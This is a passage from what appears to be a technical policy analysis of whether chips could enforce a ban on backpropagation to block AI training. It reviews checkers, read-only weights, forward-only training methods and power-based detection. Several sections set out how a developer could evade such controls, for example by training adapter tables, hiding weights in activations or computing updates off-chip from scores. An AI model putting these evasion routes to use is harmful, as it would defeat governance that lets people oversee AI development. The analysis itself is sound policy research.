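| Driver and chip | No special instruction, only loads, multiplications, additions and stores | Nothing to remove |

The program graph in the second row is the compiler's map of which steps pass data to which others.

Enzyme, a plug-in for the compiler toolkit LLVM, can generate the backward steps automatically. According to *Instead of Rewriting Foreign Code for Machine Learning, Automatically Synthesize Fast Gradients* (2020), it works on the low-level code that LLVM produces from languages such as C++, Fortran and Rust. A program can therefore contain a backward pass without calling a framework's gradient function.

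*Lattice Gauge Theory via LLVM-Level Automatic Differentiation* (2026) uses Enzyme in a method for simulating the forces between subatomic particles. Enzyme transforms the program's optimised code into a routine that passes rates of change back through the calculation in reverse order, whereas PyTorch prepares for backpropagation by recording operations as the program runs. This application doesn't train a neural network, so a ban on backpropagation on all governed chips would also stop some legitimate scientific computing.

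A library routine's name can also be a poor guide to its use. Some image-generating networks enlarge pictures with a transposed convolution, which is mathematically the same as the backward step of an ordinary convolution. On Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch has used the backward routine for both. If an authority removed every library routine with "backward" in its name, it could break inference for those networks while leaving general matrix multiplication available, which does most of the backward pass in a language model.

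### What the whole program still shows

Backpropagation is easier to recognize from the relations between operations than from any single operation. A network with 80 layers uses its weight tables in order from W₁ to W₈₀, and backpropagation then uses their transposes in reverse order. At each layer, it combines an error with the input that the layer received earlier. Finally, the program writes new values for the weights. Someone with the whole program can look for the stored inputs, the reverse order and the writes to the weights.

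A developer can disguise each of these signs, though doing so has drawbacks. For example, a program can discard the stored inputs and recompute them when needed, which takes extra computation. Scher and Thiergart mention that training programs often do this to save memory, so the absence of stored inputs doesn't rule out training.

The reverse order is harder to avoid, since backpropagation can't calculate the rate of change at layer 40 before it has the one at layer 41. A developer can still mix these steps with other work or spread them over many chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical restriction based on this order. If one group of chips held a model's early layers and another held the later ones, the network between them could let data flow only from early to late. Inference needs to send each new piece of text back to the start, but that takes a few bytes, while a backward pass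 with the tables above would send back about 8 megabytes for each batch at each boundary (at two bytes per number). They think the restriction would probably need custom networking equipment, and they are unsure how easily an operator could bypass it.

Writes to the weights are closest to what an authority cares about, because training that never changes any weights has no effect. Scher and Thiergart also propose monitoring changes to weights in memory. They rate this as medium feasibility and expect it to take less than three years, but say it is unclear how it would work or how reliable it would be.

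### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a checker that can always tell whether a program computes gradients, however well disguised the computation is. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its author wrote it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

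Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given program computes gradients. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and, if P finishes, computes the gradients of the two-weight network. The new program computes those gradients exactly when P finishes, so the checker's result would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

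Strictly, Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, while "uses backpropagation" describes how it computes it. The argument still works, because the new program runs its backpropagation routine only if P finishes.

The theorem has limited practical force because it assumes programs with unlimited memory, and real chips have a finite amount. Checking every state that a chip can be in is possible in principle but infeasible in practice, since 80 gigabytes of memory hold about 640 billion bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of states.

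Rice's theorem shows that no checker can handle every program, but an authority can decide which kinds of program to accept. Many neural networks run as a fixed sequence of operations, with no loops whose length depends on the data. A checker can list every step of such a program, and the proof above gives no reason to expect it to fail. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that blocking backpropagation "may be impossible", as Scher and Thiergart put it.

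### A gradient of what?

Even a checker that understood every step would need to know which loss the gradient refers to. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning without training* that any sequence of additions to a table of weights can be written as gradient descent on some loss. For example, adding 0.3 to a single weight w is the same as taking a gradient-descent step on the loss −3w with a learning rate of 0.1, because the gradient is −3 and subtracting 0.1 times −3 adds 0.3.

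A rule that prohibited everything mathematically equivalent to gradient descent would prohibit adding anything to a stored number. A usable rule has to specify a kind of loss, such as the error in predicting text, or a particular procedure. The narrower the rule, the more room a developer has to choose something slightly different, including training methods with no backward pass.

### Refusing whatever the checker can't prove safe

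Rice's theorem allows a checker that errs only by refusing harmless programs. Such a checker accepts a program only if it can prove that the program is free of the forbidden computation. Linux takes a similar approach with eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the operating system's core. A verifier follows the possible paths through each program and refuses to load it unless it can establish that, for instance, every memory access is safe.

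A checker for AI chips might accept only fixed sequences of operations and trace where each table came from. It could reject a program if any table computed during the run might later serve as a weight. Someone could disguise backpropagation well enough that the checker couldn't analyze the program, but the checker would then reject it.

This turns the disallow list into an allow list, as would the approved libraries that Scher and Thiergart describe. Code runs only if it belongs to an approved class, and developers must write in a style the checker can analyze. Unlike with a register of certified packages, a developer whose new program fits the approved style gets an answer without waiting for an authority to review and sign it. But the authority has to get the checker's rules right, because a mistake in them affects every program checked.

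### Making the weights read-only

A simpler rule would prevent programs from changing the weights instead of restricting operations. The chip would load a model, then block any write to the memory that holds it until the model is unloaded. In the two-weight example, a program could compute the gradients −2 and −12 but couldn't replace the weights 3 and 0.5 with 3.02 and 0.62.

This has advantages. An ordinary training program would fail at its first update, and a program that found its updates without a backward pass would fail too. The physics simulations could continue, and researchers could still use gradients to study how a finished model reacts to its input.

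Locking the weights in memory does not prevent training, because a program can read them, copy them into unlocked memory and train the copy. To stop this, the rule would have to require that every table used as a weight be in locked memory, but the chip only receives two tables to multiply, with no label marking either as a weight. The authority could require that one of the two always be locked, but then attention would stop working, because it multiplies tables that the model has just computed from the text.

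Inference also needs a lot of writable memory. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, or piece of text, to avoid recomputing them. Recent versions of Llama 70B store about a third of a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes roughly 33 gigabytes. A developer could hide a fairly large set of trainable weights there.

A common way to adapt a model leaves the original weights, W, fixed and adds the product of two narrow tables, A and B, so that a layer with input X computes XW + XAB. If W has 8,192 rows and columns and A has 16 columns, A and B together have about 262,000 entries, or 0.4 per cent as many as W. Training A and B can change how the model behaves without writing to W, and the chip would process them as more data.

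Some newer language models make the line between weights and data harder still to draw. They replace part of attention with a table that they rewrite as they read. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026), which describes a chip design for running these models, sets out the steps for a design called Gated DeltaNet. For each token, the model:

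1. looks up what the table currently returns for a list of numbers called the key;
2. subtracts this from the new value that it wants to store, which gives an error;
3. fades the old table slightly, multiplies the key by a fraction of the error, and adds the result to the table;
4. uses the updated table to produce its output.

These are the steps of learning from an example. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) derives the update for this family of models as a gradient, k(Sᵀk − v)ᵀ, where S is the table, k the key and v the value. This is an input multiplied by an error, the form Xᵀ dY takes when X has one row. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) interprets the table as a matrix of "fast" weights that the model trains while running. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) describes DeltaNet, the basic version, as taking one gradient-descent step per token, and discusses variants including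 Kimi Delta Attention.

These models perform gradient descent during ordinary inference, but without passing errors back through a stack of layers. If their tables count as weights under the read-only rule, the models can't run at all. If only the weights loaded from a file at the start count, the rule permits training in any other part of memory. A rule against passing errors back through several layers would allow these models, but enforcing it requires analyzing the whole program, which the read-only rule was supposed to avoid.

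The rule is more useful inside a certified package. A serious training run has to keep its changes over many thousands of steps. If the package locks the original weights, clears the rest of its memory after each conversation and sends out only text, a hidden copy of the weights can't easily last long enough to be trained into a new model.

### Building a training step from approved operators

A list of approved operators doesn't exclude training, because every operator in a simple training step also has a use in inference. Suppose a network has two weight tables, W₁ and W₂, an input table X, and a table of targets T.

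| Part of the training step | Operators needed | A use in ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|
| H = XW₁ and Y = HW₂ | Matrix multiplication | Every layer |
| E = Y − T | Subtraction | Subtracting an average to keep values in range |
| dW₂ = HᵀE, dH = EW₂ᵀ and dW₁ = XᵀdH | Transposition and matrix multiplication | Attention |
| W₁ − 0.01 dW₁ and W₂ − 0.01 dW₂ | Multiplication by a constant, and subtraction | Scaling and averaging |

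Real networks also contain functions other than plain multiplication. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its backward step multiplies each rate of change by one if the original number was positive and by zero otherwise, which again needs only comparison and multiplication.

Even an allow list with only one operation can permit backpropagation if the developer chooses the order of the instructions and the memory addresses they use. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) uses a computer with a single instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, repeated use of this instruction can carry out any computation, including backpropagation.

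Approving a whole program removes that choice. If the steps are fixed and none of them passes an error back to a table of weights, the program has no training step. Reviewers can establish this from the code when the program is simple enough. But an inference program mostly multiplies whatever weights it loaded by whatever input it received, so its code alone doesn't determine what it computes.

Giannou and colleagues demonstrate this with a transformer of at most 13 layers whose output becomes its next input. They give exact weights that make the transformer act as a general-purpose computer, with the input sequence supplying both program and data. One of their designs trains a neural network by gradient descent, including backpropagation, using only forward passes. They caution that their construction has nothing in common with how developers train real language models. An adversary could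 still load weights chosen to run backpropagation if a certified program accepted any weights of the right dimensions and its loop and inputs matched the design.

### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The simplest example of training within inference needs only one layer. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction as a model that has just taken a gradient-descent step. The layer omits softmax, a function that normally turns attention scores into proportions.

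Suppose the examples are an input of 1 with a target of 2, and an input of 2 with a target of 4. The task is to predict the output for an input of 3. A model with one weight, starting at zero, has errors of −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input gives −2 and −8, which average −5. With a learning rate of 0.4, one step raises the weight to 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.

Attention can reach the same answer without updating a weight. It multiplies each example's input by the new input, which gives scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. It then multiplies each target by its score and adds the results, which gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Scaling by 0.2, the learning rate divided by the number of examples, gives 6. This is the same arithmetic in a different order, but a program that does it this way never stores the trained weight.

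Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single layers of this kind on toy regression problems, mostly with ten examples of ten inputs each. The trained layers matched gradient descent almost exactly, but the researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from a prompt.

*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) extends the mathematics by proving that a transformer with 2L layers can approximate L steps of gradient descent on a two-layer neural network, which involves passing errors back through a layer. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) restores softmax and shows that L layers can exactly carry out L steps of a variant of gradient descent on a simple classification problem. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary language models have them.

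Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the evidence that real models learn in context by gradient descent is weak. They calculate that, in the weights constructed by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in two of the attention tables would be zero. The tables in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, are far less sparse. Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders. The order affected its answers, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

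The criticism by Shen and colleagues matters mainly for the scope of a ban. If every language model learned from its prompt by gradient descent, a strict ban on gradient descent would ban ordinary inference. Their experiments make that less likely. They don't rule out deliberate evasion, because an adversary needs only one set of weights that works.

Dherin and colleagues describe a looser equivalence that covers ordinary models. They prove that adding text to a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block's output as leaving the text out and making a particular small change to the block's weights. This weight change depends on the rest of the prompt, and the chip never computes it. A rule that defined training by its effect on the output would therefore cover every prompt that changes a model's answer, which is a good reason to define training by what the chip physically computes and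 stores.

*Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) describes the construction most relevant to evasion. It is a large transformer, the simulator, whose forward pass runs a smaller transformer, computes approximate gradients for it, updates it and makes predictions with the updated version. The simulator performs the backward and update steps with ordinary components such as attention and linear layers.

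The simulator can't change its own weights during inference, so Panigrahi and colleagues put the smaller model's weights among the simulator's activations, the temporary values that pass between its layers. They supply those weights as extra vectors ahead of the text. A chip that enforced a read-only rule by locking the simulator's own weights would therefore permit the whole procedure.

| Smaller model's weights | Simulator's weights | Ratio |
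|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.2 billion | 9.6 |
| 350 million | 3.4 billion | 9.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.8 billion | 8.3 |
| 2.7 billion | 21.8 billion | 8.1 |

Panigrahi and colleagues say that earlier designs would have needed trillions of weights to simulate a much simpler model. They tested simulators only for the 125-million-weight model and the similarly sized GPT-2, so the larger entries in the table are calculations. In one test, the simulator trained the 125-million-weight model on the first 30 per cent of a passage and then predicted the rest. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.6 to 29.3, while ordinary training lowered it to 29.0. On seven classification tasks with 32 examples each, the simulator averaged 76.4 per cent and ordinary training 74.6 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs.

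The extra computation might be modest. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and the simulator has nearly ten times as many weights as the smaller model. Counting weights alone, the simulator would do about three times as much arithmetic as training the smaller model directly. This rough estimate ignores attention and the extra vectors, but it is far below the 100-fold increase in computation that Scher and Thiergart want a prohibited training run to require.

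Other features make the design poorly suited to a large training run. It takes shortcuts, such as ignoring the gradients through the attention scores and updating only some of the smaller model's weights. Panigrahi and colleagues limited it to at most three steps because each step makes the simulator deeper. A long run would require extracting the updated weights after every few steps and feeding them back in.

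A certified package with the limits on weights and inputs described earlier could block that. Checking the hash of the weights would keep out the simulator, and a text-only service would neither accept the smaller model's vectors nor return its updated weights. The simulator also needs a modified form of attention during its training phase, which a standard Llama program wouldn't provide. But if a package accepted any weights and any tables of numbers, as a general inference service for researchers might, reviewers couldn't conclude from its code that it only ran inference.

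## Experiments in training without backpropagation

Even if a chip could detect and block every form of backpropagation, a developer could still train a model on it by changing the weights slightly, running the model forward to see whether the error falls, and moving the weights in the direction that reduced it. This takes only forward passes, which any chip that runs inference has to allow. The value of a perfectly enforced ban therefore depends on how much more computation such methods need than backpropagation, which varies enormously between adapting a finished model and training one from scratch.

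### Estimating gradients from two losses

The most obvious method is to change one weight at a time. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), this takes about a million forward passes for a network with a million weights, compared with one forward and one backward sweep for backpropagation. A backpropagation step takes about as much computation as three forward passes at any model size, and any substitute has to compete with that. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023) attributes this efficiency to the "cheap-gradient principle", a general result about computing derivatives.

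The two-point estimate changes all the weights at once:

1. Choose a random direction z, with one number for each weight, such as +1 or −1.
2. Add a small multiple of z, εz, to the weights w and measure the loss.
3. Subtract εz from the original weights and measure the loss again.
4. Divide the difference between the losses by 2ε, which gives the rate of change along z.
5. Multiply that rate by z to get an estimated gradient for every weight.

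As a formula, the estimate is [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε × z, where L is the loss.

The two-weight network from the previous section had weights of 3 and 0.5, a loss of 2, and gradients of −2 and −12. Let ε = 0.01 and z = (1, 1). With weights of 3.01 and 0.51 the loss is about 1.862, and with 2.99 and 0.49 it is about 2.142. Dividing the difference, −0.28, by 0.02 gives a gradient estimate of −14 for both weights. If z = (1, −1) instead, the estimates are 10 and −10. Averaging the two estimates for each weight gives −2 and −12, the correct gradients.

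Neither estimate is accurate by itself, and the second has the wrong sign for the first weight. But one step using either estimate, at the earlier learning rate of 0.01, lowers the loss, to about 0.48 for the first and 1.16 for the second.

The errors arise because the procedure measures only the combined effect of all the changes. In the first estimate, −14 is the sum of −2 and −12, but the total doesn't show how much each weight contributed. With a million weights, the estimate for each one is its own gradient plus or minus the gradients of the other 999,999. Because the signs are random, the other gradients cancel out over many directions, but any single estimate is mostly noise.

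*Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) proves that with d weights and n random directions of +1s and −1s, the expected squared error from this noise is (d − 1)/n times the squared length of the true gradient. In the example, that factor is (2 − 1)/1 = 1. The estimate of −14 and −14 misses by 12 and 2, so its squared error is 144 + 4 = 148, which equals the squared length of the true gradient, −2 and −12. With a billion weights and one direction, the factor is about a billion.

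Keeping the noise constant therefore takes twice as many directions when the model is twice as large. Each forward pass also takes about twice as much computation, so the computation per step quadruples, whereas with backpropagation it only doubles.

### Forward gradients

*Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) replaced the two loss measurements with a single forward pass that computes a rate of change alongside each intermediate value. In the example with z = (1, 1), this would give exactly −14, with no need to choose ε. The paper proved that the resulting "forward gradient" is correct on average, and reported training up to twice as fast as backpropagation in some cases.

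The speed comes from shorter runs. According to Baydin and colleagues, this forward calculation typically takes 1 to 3 times as long as running the program alone, while backpropagation takes 5 to 10 times as long, though both figures depend heavily on the program. Choosing a random direction still adds noise. Fournier, Rivaud and colleagues (2023), in *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?*, found that directions from small auxiliary networks attached to parts of an image model worked much better than random ones. These directions are themselves gradients of a local loss, so a strict ban might cover them.

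A fair comparison with backpropagation multiplies the time each step takes by the number of steps. *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) does this for a forward-gradient method and finds the method slower overall. The slowdown that theory predicts from the number of weights appeared in practice when the baseline was carefully tuned. A badly tuned baseline would have hidden it, which is a reason for caution about speed-ups reported in this literature.

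### Training each layer separately

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, proposed in 2022, avoids passing errors between layers. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes two forward passes, one on real ("positive") data and one on "negative" data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to raise a score called goodness on the positive data and lower it on the negative data. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) explains that goodness is the sum of the squares of the layer's outputs and that the negative data are corrupted examples.

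Each layer still computes a gradient for its own weights, but a rule against passing errors back through several layers would permit that. The drawback is that layers can't adjust to suit later ones. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as, in effect, fitting a series of networks with one hidden layer each instead of one deep network.

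*NoProp* (2025) presents a training method that doesn't run a full forward pass. It was tested on three standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs), and reports an improvement over earlier methods that don't use backpropagation. The paper's full title describes training "without Full Back-propagation", so some versions of a ban might still cover part of the method. These image results provide little evidence about whether training layers separately would work for large language models.

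### Fine-tuning with forward passes

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually for a particular task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed that the two-point estimate works well for this. Their method, MeZO, uses one random direction per step. Storing that direction would take as much memory as the model, so MeZO stores only the random-number generator's seed and regenerates the direction when needed. Training then takes about as much memory as inference. On one Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, MeZO could tune a model with 30 billion weights, compared with 2.7 billion for backpropagation using Adam, a standard rule for turning gradients into weight updates.

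Malladi and colleagues compared the methods on OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, using 1,000 training examples for each of 11 tasks. MeZO beat backpropagation or came within one percentage point of it on seven tasks. It did worse on the other four, in some cases by a wide margin.

| Task | Score before tuning | Best of three MeZO versions | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
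| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| Filling in a missing name (ReCoRD) | 81.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| Picking correct answers about a paragraph (MultiRC) | 46.9 | 63.7 | 71.1 |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another (CB) | 46.4 | 69.6 | 83.9 |

They also tuned a model with 66 billion weights. On most tasks it did better than the untuned model with examples in its prompt, but they didn't run backpropagation at that size.

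"Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" reports that MeZO took 20,000 steps on OPT-13B and backpropagation took 625. A step takes a different amount of computation under each method, so the 32-fold difference in steps is not a 32-fold difference in computation. In the paper's implementation, tuning a 30-billion-weight model with MeZO took half as many GPU-hours as backpropagation, though the paper warns that this depends heavily on the implementation.

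The backpropagation baseline also used more memory than necessary because it didn't use checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) calculates that MeZO can use up to 24 times less memory than backpropagation, but only about 5 times less when backpropagation uses checkpointing, and that the advantage falls toward a factor of 2 for larger models. *FZOO* (2025), which introduces a faster forward-only method, reports that no earlier one came close to Adam's speed without using more memory than inference.

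A developer who had to use MeZO would therefore probably pay more than with well-optimised backpropagation, and on some tasks would get a worse model. But a penalty as large as Scher and Thiergart's 100-fold target looks very unlikely. MeZO took half the GPU-hours of the backpropagation baseline, so a 100-fold penalty would require that baseline to be 200 times less efficient than a well-optimised one.

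### Why fine-tuning seems to escape the noise

By the formula above, a model with 13 billion weights should have been nearly impossible to tune with one random direction per step. Malladi and colleagues themselves derive the standard warning that, without further assumptions, the largest safe step shrinks as the number of weights grows, and training slows by the same factor.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" argues that most of the noise in MeZO's gradient estimates barely affects the loss. Near a well-trained model, the loss curves sharply in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest, so most of a random step has little effect. The paper proves that the slowdown then depends on the "effective rank", roughly the number of sharply curved directions, instead of the number of weights. Two observations support this. Tuning fewer weights didn't make MeZO much faster,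 and earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning can work while varying fewer than 200 numbers.

However, measuring the effective rank of a large language model took too much computation, so its value is still assumed. *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling* (2026) still treats a slowdown proportional to the number of weights as the main drawback of zero-order methods, and one that grows as models reach 10 billion weights. These positions are compatible if the proportional slowdown is a worst case that fine-tuning usually avoids.

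Both results depend on earlier training, which a new network with random weights lacks. MeZO worked only with prompts that made the new task resemble the text prediction the model had already learned, and the proof assumes a model that has trained for many steps on the task.

### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Evolution strategies apply the same idea to many random directions at once. Each worker tests a slightly different version of the model and gives it a score. The update is the average of the random changes, weighted by their scores. A score can be anything the developer can measure, including whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct.

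This makes evolution strategies well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones. Backpropagation has less of an advantage there because a single reward for a long answer is already a noisy signal. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights.

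*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes Qiu and colleagues' method as stronger than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues' method used only around a hundred different perturbations per update.

Giving each worker a separate full set of altered weights is slow. EGGROLL, a method from Sarkar and colleagues, builds every random change from two narrow tables, like the A and B tables in the previous section. The workers can then share the main matrix multiplication and each add a small correction. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL trains billion-weight models a hundred times as fast as ordinary evolution strategies, reaching up to 91 per cent of the speed of pure inference.

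Sarkar and colleagues also tested EGGROLL on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-weight version of RWKV, a recurrent language model that keeps a fixed-size memory as it reads. One GPU could produce 1,024 answers in parallel with EGGROLL and 64 with GRPO. They describe EGGROLL as competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks.

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) extended the tests to models with up to 14 billion weights. Its variant needs one evaluation per direction instead of two. Given equal time, the variant beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and never did significantly worse. These results show that forward-only training at this scale is improving, but not how it compares with backpropagation.

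### Pre-training from scratch

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a language model starts from random weights and learns from a large body of text. Sarkar and colleagues pre-trained a small six-layer recurrent model. They stored every weight as an 8-bit integer and tested up to 1,048,576 perturbed versions of the model per update. Its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation.

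This isn't evidence that evolution strategies are better for pre-training, because the two models had different designs and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, the Adam variant that is standard for pre-training. Sarkar and colleagues also found that pre-training needed very large numbers of perturbed versions of the model, and they consider two-point methods such as MeZO unsuitable for it.

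Chaubard and colleagues give a better idea of how much compute training without backpropagation takes. They trained recurrent models with about 8.4 million weights for about 150 GPU-hours on Nvidia RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards. A single network reached a loss of 2.00 with either 64 or 1,024 random directions per step. More directions made each update more accurate but allowed fewer updates in the same GPU time. Their version of EGGROLL reached a loss of 2.21.

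Splitting the model into two smaller networks, each trained on its own part of the data, reduced the loss to 1.76. Each network was then affected only by noise from its own weights, but the two could no longer learn shared representations. An ensemble of 256 tiny networks with the same total number of weights reached 1.68, using about 60 times as much computation as an eight-network version that reached 1.71. Even these experiments weren't purely forward-only, because the output layers learned from exact gradients, although computing those gradients required no backward pass through the rest of the network.

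With 64 directions, each step takes 128 forward passes, roughly 43 times the computation of a backpropagation step on the same batch. With 1,024 directions, it takes nearly 700 times as much. The multiple for a full training run would be larger still because the forward-only gradients are very noisy even with this many directions.

Two of the same researchers had earlier reported much more optimistic results in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization* (Chaubard and Kochenderfer, 2025), where recurrent networks converged up to 19 times faster than with backpropagation and used far less memory. Recurrent networks on long inputs are a favourable case for forward-only methods, since backpropagation has to store the results of every step through the input. The 2026 experiments stop at 8.4 million weights, and Chaubard and colleagues say that forward-only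 methods struggle to improve as models grow. The later work seems the better guide to language-model pre-training.

The clearest failure involved a model with 355 million weights. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model with the structure of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in separate runs with AdamW and a forward-only method like MeZO. After the same number of steps, AdamW's loss was below 3.0, while the forward-only run had stalled near 8.5. A loss of 3.0 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a random choice among about 20 tokens, and 8.5 to that of a choice among about 4,900. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

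Ma and colleagues also measured how closely the estimates aligned with the true gradient, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The expected size for one random direction is √(2/(πd)), where d is the number of weights being trained. This is about 0.00004 for this model and 0.0009 when fine-tuning about 790,000 added weights. The experiment shows that the low-compute version that works for fine-tuning fails here. It doesn't rule out forward-only pre-training at this size, because using many more directions per step would have helped.

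### What a perfectly enforced ban would buy

A ban on backpropagation would mostly make fine-tuning more expensive. Researchers have fine-tuned models with billions of weights without it, and developers could apply the same methods to any available model, such as Llama 70B. This leaves a large gap in the ban, because reinforcement learning underpins many of the strongest language models, as Qiu and colleagues point out. But the published tests involve much smaller models and simpler tasks than frontier reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how much a developer could improve an existing model this way.

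Small-scale pre-training without backpropagation takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation per step and probably gives a worse result. But a run that takes 150 hours on a consumer card is still cheap. The ban would therefore be a nuisance for people training tiny models, and would stop people from training medium-sized ones, such as the 355-million-weight model, unless they had a much better method or a very large budget.

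None of these experiments shows a substitute for backpropagation in frontier-scale pre-training, and the amount of computation required may be the reason. By a rough extrapolation, a 70-billion-weight model would need about 540,000 directions per step to match the noise level of Chaubard and colleagues' single network with 64 directions. That would take roughly 360,000 times the computation of a backpropagation step. The multiple could be much lower if large models tolerate more noise or if, as in fine-tuning, few directions matter. It would have to fall more than a thousandfold to get below Scher and Thiergart's 100-fold threshold.

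With current methods, a perfect ban would probably prevent frontier pre-training on the chips it covered. Over a longer period, the ban might only delay such training. Much of the existing research aims to save memory or use simpler hardware, and a ban would give well-funded developers a stronger reason to look for alternatives. EGGROLL's hundredfold speed-up came from one change to how the chip handles perturbations, although this made the forward passes faster without reducing the number needed.

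The ban would also have to cover every chip in a training run, because chips that block backpropagation could still speed up training on chips that allow it. In a method by Ma and colleagues, one server computes the gradients by ordinary backpropagation while other chips run forward passes on perturbed copies of the model to estimate how sharply the loss curves for each weight. The server uses these estimates to help set the size of each update, and the method tolerates noise in them. In a test with 770 million weights, it took 3.9 hours to reach a loss that AdamW reached in 7.5, and the best speedup they reported was a factor of 2.2. They emulated the additional chips on a single server with eight H100s, and each step needed 1,024 extra forward passes.

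### Forbidding weight updates instead

A ban on changing weights would in principle cover all these methods, because each produces a model with different weights. It would immediately stop the ordinary version of MeZO, which writes to the weights four times per step: to move them in one direction, to move them in the opposite direction, to restore them, and to apply the update.

EGGROLL is harder to stop. Each random change sits in its own pair of narrow tables, so the chip can test thousands of changes without altering the main weights. Some inference servers already do something similar when they serve many customized versions of one model at once. Each test produces a single score, and a computer not covered by the rule could use the scores and random seeds to calculate the new weights. The operator would then load the updated model onto the chip as if it were a new one. A lock that kept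 the weights read-only until the operator unloaded the model would permit this.

Scher and Thiergart's one-way network between early and late layers wouldn't help either, since only scores have to leave the chips. Limits on the size of a program's output also protect little once someone can perturb the weights. Malladi and colleagues calculate that, for a 66-billion-weight model, the seed and the 20,000 measured rates of change from a MeZO run take up less than 0.1 megabytes. Anyone with the original model could use them to reconstruct the fine-tuned version without the training data.

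A certified package could block these routes if it fixed the hash of the weights and rejected added tables from users. The operator then couldn't perturb the model or load an updated one. But such a package would also prevent services from letting customers run their own fine-tuned versions, unless the authority certified each set of added tables.

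## Experiments in telling training from inference

Enforcing a disallow list requires recognising the forbidden activity, which is difficult because backpropagation uses much the same arithmetic as inference. Researchers have looked for physical signs of training, such as the electricity a chip draws or the data it exchanges with other chips. A developer who disguises the code still has to hide these signs separately. In experiments so far, researchers have detected ordinary training very reliably and disguised training less reliably. None of the experiments described here tested a disguised training run on a large, real cluster.

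### How training differs from the outside

When many chips train one model, they run the forward and backward passes at high power, then exchange gradients at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of about one second, with power falling by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange. The chips' power rises and falls together because every step waits for the slowest chip. A service that answers customers has no steady power cycle, since requests start and finish all the time.

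| Signal | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | A regular cycle, with a short dip when the weights change | Irregular, following customers' requests |
| Utilisation of the arithmetic units | High during the forward and backward passes | High while reading a prompt, lower while generating text |
| Memory traffic | Reads and rewrites the weights, along with gradients and running averages | Reads the weights repeatedly and writes mainly intermediate results |
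| Stored weights | Change at every update | Stay fixed until the operator loads another model |
| Direction of data between early and late layers | Forward, then back | Forward, apart from a few bytes for each new token |
| Network volume between copies of the model | A gradient for every weight | Almost none |

Reading a prompt is the hardest part of inference to tell from training. The chip processes many tokens at once, as in the forward pass of a training step, so its arithmetic units are busy. When the chip generates text one token at a time, those units are idle much of the time while data loads from memory.

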